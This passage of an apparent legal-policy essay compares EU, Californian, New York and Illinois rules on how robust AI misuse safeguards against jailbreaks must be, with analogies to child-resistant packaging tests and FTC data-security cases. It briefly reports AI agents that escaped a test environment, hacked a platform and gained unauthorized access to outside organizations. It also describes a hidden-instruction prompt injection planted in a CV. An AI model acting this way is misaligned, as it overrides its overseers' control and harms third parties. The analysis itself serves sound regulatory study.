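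The code is better read as letting a developer count only on safeguards that will survive the kind of release it has chosen. If anyone could easily train away the model's refusals, the developer would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without them, or withhold its parameters. One example of a safeguard in the code is withholding the parameters at first.

### Why industry custom is not enough

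The glossary defines best practice as the method that developers of these models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". An appropriate safeguard may meet either standard or be newer still, as long as it is suitable and necessary for its purpose. In the chapter's opening recitals, signatories recognize that they will "often" have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

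Even best practice can demand more than industry custom. Suppose five developers agree that a filter that reads the whole conversation catches more attacks than one that reads each message separately, but four of them use the second kind because it is cheaper. Best practice would then require the first kind, even though most of the industry doesn't use it. An American court could reach the same result under *The T.J. Hooper*, but it would first have to find that the industry had lagged in adopting the better filter. Signatories of the code have already accepted that common practice does not determine their obligations.

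The state-of-the-art standard is more demanding still. A signatory may have to adopt new research before practitioners do, which negligence law does not expect of developers, or else explain why its older defense is good enough. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of their reasons for relying on a best practice or state-of-the-art method, and to give them to the Commission's AI Office on request.

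The main weakness of the ladder is that the code does not list which defenses belong on each level. FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard would be useful evidence of best practice. The state of the art is harder to identify, partly because companies keep some defenses secret.

The code also does not require unbreakable safeguards. Several of its provisions assume that some safeguards will fail, and a successful jailbreak does not by itself put a signatory in breach. The code does not encourage developers to block everything that looks suspicious, either. Its drafters describe targeted methods as an advance in the state of the art, and give the example of reducing biosecurity risks without unduly weakening a model's usefulness for medical research.

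### One filter, from testing to repair

Suppose a developer relies on a filter to keep criminals from using its model to find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. The developer must test the filter under attack before release, and Appendix 3.3 ties the breadth and depth of this testing to how far its case for release depends on the filter. A modest test may be enough if only vetted security firms will use the model. If the public will have access and the filter is the main obstacle, the developer must test it much more thoroughly. In either case, it must use techniques that are at least state of the art, and consider whether anyone has got past the filter and how likely the filter is to weaken later.

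The code requires the developer's testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals the developer has in mind. Testers must also have enough time, and the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Independent outside testers must normally test the model too. The four private firms that attacked GPT-5.6 spent more than a month on it, about as long as the code suggests.

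The code sets no pass mark for these tests, either as a share of attacks stopped or as a number of hours. It is much more exact about theft of a model's unreleased parameters, which signatories must protect against several kinds of thief, including groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. For jailbreaks, each developer chooses its attackers when it writes its own risk scenarios. Samwald and colleagues could have described a typical jailbreaker in similar detail, so that every filter would face the same kind of attacker.

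If the filter stops 99 of 100 test attacks, the developer cannot assume it will do as well after release. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the tests and the possibility that people will circumvent or disable the safeguard. The code requires only that this margin be appropriate. The margin should be wide for a model like GPT-5.6, whose safeguards AISI kept breaking.

Under Measure 4.2, the developer may then release the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model as necessary, improve the safeguards, and assess the risks again. It could, for example, offer the hacking functions only to vetted companies. Scholars dispute whether negligence law covers the decision to release a model, but the code makes that decision part of the developer's duty.

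The developer must explain its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe every safeguard, how it satisfies Measure 5.1, and its limitations. The report must also compare the risks when the safeguards are in place with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. For example, it might write that it would reconsider whether its filter is adequate if a universal jailbreak began circulating publicly.

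The public sees much less, because signatories publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may leave out anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. But they must keep the underlying documentation for at least ten years after release. A European claimant who seeks a court order for disclosure under the product liability directive will therefore have specific documents to request.

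After release, the developer must keep monitoring for problems. It must give independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. If the researchers follow certain rules, the developer may not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings. It can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. These protections make it harder for a company to keep a weak filter secret by threatening the people who discover it.

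If one of those researchers finds a universal jailbreak, and the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that it materially undermines the case for release, Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report within a reasonable time. A minor jailbreak would not require an update. Anthropic could argue that the jailbreak Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 was minor, since weaker models could do the same work. Even if nothing goes wrong, signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

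If a criminal uses a jailbreak to cause a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send the authorities an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death. In a later report, the developer must analyze the root cause, including how anyone got around the safeguards. The code's recitals state that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not stop a claimant from using the facts in the report.

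### Who decides which risks are acceptable

How robust a signatory's safeguards must be depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the signatory proposes that level itself. Under Measure 4.1, it divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. One tier for cyberattacks might cover models that help a beginner write simple malicious software, and a higher one might cover models that break into well-defended networks unaided. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory states which safeguards it would need at each tier and explains why they would keep the risk acceptable.

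These choices can change what the developer with two filters in the earlier example must do. The two filters left a 0.8% yearly chance of harm, and negligence law did not require the further layer that would have cut it to 0.3%. If the developer's framework limits yearly risk to 0.5%, the developer must add the layer, reduce the risk another way, or withhold the model. If the limit is 2.5%, a single filter that leaves a 2% risk might be enough, although leaving out the second filter would be careless under negligence law. The safety margin might rule out a risk that close to the limit, but the developer sets the margin as well.

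Unlike the Hand formula, Measure 4.1 does not mention the cost of better safeguards or the benefits of the model. A developer that has set a strict limit cannot excuse missing it by showing that compliance would be expensive, but it can consider that expense when it chooses the limit.

The code limits signatories' freedom by requiring them to justify their criteria, use state-of-the-art methods to estimate risks, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. They must also record how and why they change the framework, so the office could see if a company relaxed a limit shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded it. This arrangement is close to the management-based regulation that Coglianese and Crum prefer.

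The code works only if the regulator can check what firms tell it. In a letter to EU leaders in November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell argued that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. A false claim about a filter should be fairly easy to expose, because officials can attack the filter themselves. Showing that a company's limit is too lenient would be harder, because the code sets no limit to compare it with.

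### The code's legal force

The binding obligations come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through simulated attacks, to assess and reduce the risks, to report serious incidents, and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. It sets no standard for how well a misuse safeguard must resist attack. The code sets one for companies that choose to sign it.

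According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code, which both the Commission and a board of member-state representatives consider adequate. But the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find that a signatory had failed to reduce a systemic risk, even if it had formally taken every step. Under Article 55, developers can rely on the code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that would give those who follow it a legal presumption of compliance.

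Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta or DeepSeek. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which commits it to sufficient robustness. Its Grok 4.5 model did poorly in FAR.AI's comparison. That result gives the AI Office a good reason to ask how xAI justified the release, but it does not prove a breach, because a model that gives attackers little help may not need strong safeguards.

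A company that does not sign the code must still obey Article 55 and show in some other adequate way that it complies. It could in principle argue that Article 55 requires less robustness than Measure 5.1, since the chairs who led the drafting describe the chapter as "a way of complying" with the act in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But it would have to persuade officials who have already endorsed the code.

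An injured person cannot sue a signatory just for breaking the code, but the code may help with a claim under the product liability directive. Because the code is voluntary, the claimant would have to rely on Article 55 to use the directive's presumption about mandatory safety requirements. The developer could reply that Article 55 protects society from large-scale risks and does not set safety requirements to protect individuals. That reply would be weaker if a patient were injured because a large cyberattack disabled a hospital, since the article is meant to prevent such attacks.

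The code could also matter in American courts, where published standards and a company's own promises are evidence of reasonable care. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models, and suggests it may shape expectations elsewhere. A plaintiff could argue that a company that promised Europeans state-of-the-art safeguards knew how to provide them to everyone. The company would answer that it signed the code to comply with European law, but that would not explain why the same precaution was unreasonable in the United States.

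### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider any commitments the company made in the code when setting a fine. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models that were already on the market when the obligations began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

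The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv for its article *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the subjects included protection against theft, outside evaluators' access to models, companies' responses to outsiders' safety recommendations, and monitoring of how people use a model after release. The answers may contain evidence about jailbreaks, but none of the subjects she listed directly covers how well a filter withstands attack.

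The first investigations also concern a different danger. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Uuk's newsletter reported that the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how they had changed their safety practices and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

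Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The code covers development as well as release, so signatories may have promised more than the Commission can enforce. The exemption matters less for misuse safeguards, because most jailbreakers can attack a model only after its release, when the act plainly applies.

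Staffing may be a more serious limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team that size cannot repeatedly attack every leading model, although it could use outside testers or start with models whose safeguards others have already broken.

The European Commission has begun to publish guidance on the code, including *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), a study of which people inside a company should be responsible for systemic risk. The study does not cover Measure 5.1, but its method could help interpret it. The method considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, and proportionality. Applied to "sufficiently robust", the purpose supports strict demands on a model that could help someone build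 a biological weapon, while proportionality supports lighter demands where a jailbreak would unlock little dangerous capability.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act also requires robustness, but mainly against a different kind of attack, in which unauthorized outsiders exploit a system's weaknesses to change how it behaves. The article applies to high-risk AI systems, a category that depends on what people use a system for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their use.

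Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in her CV, in white text on a white background, telling the hiring software to rank her first. Article 15 requires the software's maker to guard against this, because the applicant is tampering with a system that an employer relies on. The article usually doesn't apply when someone jailbreaks a general chatbot to get help with a crime, because the potential for misuse doesn't by itself make the chatbot a high-risk system, and the person is one of its own users.

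Like Measure 5.1, Article 15 does not set a pass mark, but it directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness, which could eventually give regulators numbers to apply.

The duty has not yet taken effect because EU legislators postponed it in a law called the AI Omnibus. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Once the duty applies, a software company that sells banks a loan-assessment system running on an OpenAI model will be responsible for the system's robustness under Article 15, while OpenAI will remain responsible for the model's systemic risks under Article 55.

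## What California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have statutes on frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, but none specifies how strong safeguards must be. The EU's code, by contrast, commits its signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust". Legislators in California and New York passed bills with a more demanding duty, but California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's legislature repealed the duty before it took effect.

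### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced the California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The June 2024 version of California's SB 1047 required developers to write a safety protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that they would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). In August, Senator Wiener changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout the bill.

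The change matters most when a developer has worked carefully and its safeguard is still weak. Suppose a company's model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company installs every defense its competitors use and hires good testers, who find a universal jailbreak in six hours. The company blocks it, and a week later the testers find another. Under reasonable care, the company can argue that no careful developer would have done more. Under reasonable assurance, however careful it had been, the company would need grounds for confidence that the remaining risk was acceptable, and its own test results would be evidence against that.

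Some opponents exaggerated what the bill required, claiming that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The opponents still had a reason to worry, because Brookings accepts that methods for finding out what a model can do were still developing, so a developer could not have known how many hours of failed attacks would satisfy a court.

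One of the bill's sponsors gave a similar reason for the change. Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. He added that reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. Brookings concluded that the new wording probably meant less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty.

Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called the bill's amendments "window dressing", and another critic asked of reasonable care, "Who evaluates this?", according to SC Media. A court would have evaluated it, in a suit by the state's attorney general. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed what the court should consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful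 models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. None of these was conclusive. Tests like FAR.AI's would have been useful evidence for comparing a developer's protocol with its competitors'.

Supporters argued that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under tort law and that the bill only clarified it. That is largely true of the duty, but the bill would also have let the state enforce it. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the penalty could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The August amendments limited these penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings considers this limit, which Anthropic had requested, the most significant amendment.

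### The ban on releasing dangerous models

SB 1047 also prohibited a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This clause did not mention care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

Under this clause, the company whose testers kept finding jailbreaks might have had to withhold its model despite doing everything a careful developer would do. Scholars disagree about whether negligence law can require that. The clause would have settled the question in California for the most serious harms, though it would not have required unbreakable safeguards. A court could still have weighed a model's benefits in deciding whether its risk was unreasonable. The bill also excluded harms from information an ordinary person could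 find elsewhere, so a jailbreak that revealed only such information would not have counted.

The ban was a particular problem for open-weight models because it covered copies that other people had modified, and the bill counted removing safeguards as a modification. Brookings reports that people could strip the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. It accepts that a jury might therefore find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions.

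Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. This objection concerns which models the law covers, so it would apply equally to a strict robustness standard or a mild duty to publish.

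New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original text similarly barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the resulting amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

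MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how the amendment replaced much of the act with California's newer and milder law. The amendment also removed the ban on release. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still has an introductory finding about developers "taking due care", as California's law does. A judge might use that finding to interpret the act, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty for ignoring it.

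### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it much narrower than SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, and notes that it does not prescribe particular standards for what developers disclose. Legislators had already removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' objections.

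The California law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

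Several of the required topics concern safeguards. The developer must describe how it approaches:

- incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices";
- applying safeguards when a model has dangerous abilities;
- reviewing whether those safeguards are adequate before it releases the model;
- using third parties to assess how effective the safeguards are.

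The word "approaches" weakens all of these requirements. Signatories of the EU's code must bring in outside testers in most cases, while a Californian developer only has to explain its approach to outside testing. The committee read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that a company could comply by saying that it does not use outside testers. The statute also does not define "adequate". A developer could publish a framework that allows it to release a model whose safeguards an expert can break in a day, as long as it describes and follows its process.

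When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, so it can leave out a working jailbreak. But it must describe the redactions, justify them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

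The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its biology safeguards withstand expert attack after outside testers broke them within hours. An executive who never read the test report might believe the announcement, but the company would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. If the testers had found nothing and someone discovered a new jailbreak a month after the announcement, the exemption would probably protect the company. A vague claim that safeguards are "strong" would be harder to prove false.

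### The misuse these laws leave out

SB 53 covers only a small share of the misuse that safeguards are meant to stop. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading its developer's or user's control. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

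The shootings in Florida and Tumbler Ridge had too few victims to meet the definition. A very costly cyberattack could also fall outside it if a criminal directed the jailbroken model step by step, because a human would have been overseeing the model. This is a strange gap, since someone who jailbreaks a model to attack a hospital may well want to supervise the attack.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak generally doesn't count as one until it leads to catastrophic harm. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had 72 hours to report a critical failure of its controls that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons that was circulating online could have met that test before anyone used it. Under SB 53, the developer can fix the same weakness without reporting it.

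### The framework as a binding standard

SB 53 sets no required level of resistance to jailbreaks, but a developer that sets one for itself must meet it. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model with advanced biological abilities if outside experts can find a universal jailbreak in less than 40 hours. If the experts find one in six hours and the company releases the model anyway, it has violated the statute, even if nobody ever misuses the model. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) confirms that a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

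A competitor that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could release a similar model after the same test result, and the attorney general would have trouble proving a violation. The 40-hour rule is a performance standard only for the first company. Likewise, whether OpenAI complied with SB 53 when it released GPT-5.6 after AISI's repeated jailbreaks depends on what OpenAI had promised.

The company can also change its promise, and it has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore lower the threshold from 40 hours to five, release the model the next day, and publish both documents three weeks later. The justification would at least put the change on record. Under the EU's code, the company would also have to find the remaining risk acceptable before release.

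This arrangement rewards developers for promising little, although promises can help them win customers or show a court that they took care.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires a framework covering nearly the same topics as California's, but a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. That wording gives the state a better argument against a framework that contains only general aims.

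Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 7, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's wording on frameworks but also requires an annual independent audit.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
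| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
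| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

All three states shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In any of these states, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue faces a penalty of at most $3 million per violation, compared with a fine of up to $300 million under the EU's AI Act.

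New York could make safeguards easier to compare through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps require every large developer to publish how long outside experts took to find a universal jailbreak. A rule that set a minimum number of hours would be much harder to justify, because the act's power to add duties concerns reporting and publishing information.

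Injured people cannot sue under the New York or Illinois statute, but both laws preserve duties and remedies under other law. A victim can still sue for negligence and offer a violation of the statute as evidence. New York's act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as the person who jailbroke its model, was responsible for the harm.

Illinois senators also had before them a bill that, unlike SB 315, would shield some developers from liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A company that carelessly left out an inexpensive filter could have escaped liability by publishing those documents.

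### What an auditor could check

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to examine its compliance with the Illinois law's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

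If the company in the earlier example operated in Illinois, its auditor could check the 40-hour promise in detail. The auditor could find out who attacked the model, how much time and information they had, and when they first succeeded. It could compare the date of that first success with the release date, and check whether the company deployed the same filter the experts tested. It could also compare the company's public statements with the original test report.

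The auditor of the competitor that promised "appropriate safeguards" could confirm that the company held a meeting to review its safeguards, but would have no threshold to judge them against. The law also doesn't require an auditor to decide whether a framework is strict enough, so a company could pass its audit by faithfully following a weak plan.

SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring developers to state their protocol's requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check compliance. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Illinois adopted the audit but neither of these rules. It does require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which will make companies' results easier to collect but not necessarily comparable.

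It is also unclear whether auditors can attack the model themselves. The law gives them access to "materials" but does not mention testing. An auditor could argue that it cannot verify a claim that the model resists attacks without trying a few, and the requirement for technical expertise supports that reading. The developer could answer that the law calls for an audit of compliance, which the auditor can complete by reading records.

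The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the attorney general. If the report shows that the developer broke its own framework, the attorney general will have good evidence for a suit.

### Companion chatbots under SB 243

Another California law, SB 243, addresses some of the harms that SB 53 leaves out. It covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It applies to models and companies of any size. Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

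Before letting a companion chatbot talk to users, an operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must maintain it while the chatbot is in use. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish details of it. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take "reasonable measures" to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

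The law does not specify how well the self-harm protocol must work against a user who tries to get around it. An operator could argue that it complied by maintaining a sensible protocol, even if a teenager defeated it by claiming to be writing a story. The teenager's family could answer that a protocol that fails against a familiar excuse is hardly "for preventing" the content. The wording supports both readings, but the second fits the law's purpose better.

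Unlike the frontier statutes, SB 243 lets injured people sue. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and can seek an injunction. A court may therefore interpret SB 243's safeguard duty before any attorney general brings a case about a frontier framework. The Raines cannot base a claim on SB 243 because their son died before it took effect.

### Enforcement and the threat of federal pre-emption

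No suit to enforce SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that developers have complied, because outsiders can see whether a company has published a framework but usually not whether it ran the tests it promised. The state may have to rely on employees who report violations, whom the law protects from retaliation (McGuireWoods, 2025). California is also not due to publish its first summary of incident reports until 2027.

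The federal government has tried to displace state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces the effort from December 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws, such as one in Colorado.

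None of these steps repealed a state statute. An executive order cannot do that, and the task force would have to persuade a court that federal law or the Constitution overrides the state's rules. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI law, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled.

Congress could override the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

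Trahan has since called for "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect people more than the federal bill does. Illinois could then argue that its audit requirement would survive. Deciding which law is more protective could be difficult if a state required more audits but the federal law required better tests.

Even without that change, the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable law and protections for minors. Ordinary negligence claims over a broken safeguard should therefore survive, and SB 243's rules for minors probably would too. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, the month the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

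## Laws that measure resistance and laws that ask for reasonable security

None of the three state statutes sets a required level of resistance to jailbreaks. Federal law has set a required level of resistance to opening by children for medicine bottles since the 1970s. For data security, American regulators and courts have mostly asked whether a company's precautions were reasonable. In both fields, the safeguard has to stop people who are trying to get past it.

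### Testing a bottle cap on children

Under the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can require special packaging for dangerous household substances, such as aspirin, turpentine and most prescription pills. The agency sets the result that a package must achieve, but it may not prescribe a design, so each manufacturer chooses its own.

The procedure appears in eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, the online text of the federal rules. A tester takes two children, aged between 42 and 51 months, to a familiar place such as their nursery school and gives them five minutes to open identical packages. They can bang or pry at the packages, talk to each other, and watch each other. If either child hasn't opened the package by then, the tester opens another one in front of them without explaining how, tells them they can use their teeth, and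 gives them five more minutes.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. Testing starts with 50 children. The package passes at once if no more than three open it in the first five minutes and no more than five in the full ten. It fails if 11 open it in the first period or 15 overall. If the result is in between, the manufacturer tests another 50, and so on up to 200 children, of whom up to 40 may open the package.

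The threshold for passing early is stricter than 80% because a package can do well in a small sample by chance. If one child in five could open a package, and the children acted independently, the chance that five or fewer out of 50 would open it would be only about 5%. A regulator that judged a filter on 50 attempted jailbreaks would need a similar margin.

The rule allows a known failure rate. Its definition of special packaging doesn't require keeping every child out, so a manufacturer complies even if one tested child in five reached the pills. To limit the burden on adults, the rule also requires that at least 90 out of 100 people aged 50 to 70 be able to open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close a second one within a minute. For elderly or disabled people who can't manage special packaging, a manufacturer may sell one size in an ordinary package, labeled for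 households without young children.

A cap must also keep working for the number of openings customary for its size and contents. An equivalent rule for chatbots would require tests of long conversations, where OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken. For pills in individual blisters, a test counts as a failure only if the child reaches more than eight units or an amount that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever is lower. Anthropic's distinction between minor and universal jailbreaks likewise depends on how much the attacker obtains.

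### Poisonings after the rule

*Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a medical review, reports that in large population studies, deaths from medicines among children under five fell by nearly 45% after child-resistant packaging was introduced. CPSC staff credit the packaging rules with saving more than 900 American children, according to *Chasing red herrings*, a study of whether visual distractions slow children down. The evidence that the packaging helped is strong, though better emergency treatment may explain part of the decline.

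The review also notes that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances in compliant packaging. This is weaker evidence against the caps than it sounds, because if nearly all medicines come in such packaging, most of the remaining poisonings will involve it, however many the caps prevent. Similarly, if most misuse of AI involves models with filters, that alone doesn't show the filters are useless. The review describes the caps mainly as a way to delay a child until an adult steps in.

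Adults often undo the packaging's protection themselves. In a set of child poisonings described by the CDC, the federal public health agency, someone had failed to close the cap properly in 18% of cases and had moved the medicine to a different container in 25%. CPSC (1994) explained that it had written the original test, which used adults aged 18 to 45, before child-resistant packaging was in wide use. Its chairman, Ann Brown, argued in a statement (CPSC 1995) that people leave off caps that are too difficult to use, which defeats the caps' purpose. The agency's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) therefore brought in the panel of older adults.

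A law that tested AI safeguards only against attackers would ignore ordinary users, whereas even the original packaging test included younger adults. Developers could pass the test by blocking a large share of harmless requests, and frustrated users might move to a model with weaker safeguards.

### Wyndham and the missing firewalls

In 2005, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, began bringing cases against companies with poor data security. It had no list of required safeguards and relied instead on a statute that prohibits "unfair" business practices, meaning those that cause or are likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

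Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that they stole more than 619,000 people's payment card details, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud. According to Judge Ambro's opinion in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the username and password for remote access at one hotel were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. The FTC also alleged that Wyndham stored card numbers in readable text and did not check for malware that hackers had used in an earlier attack.

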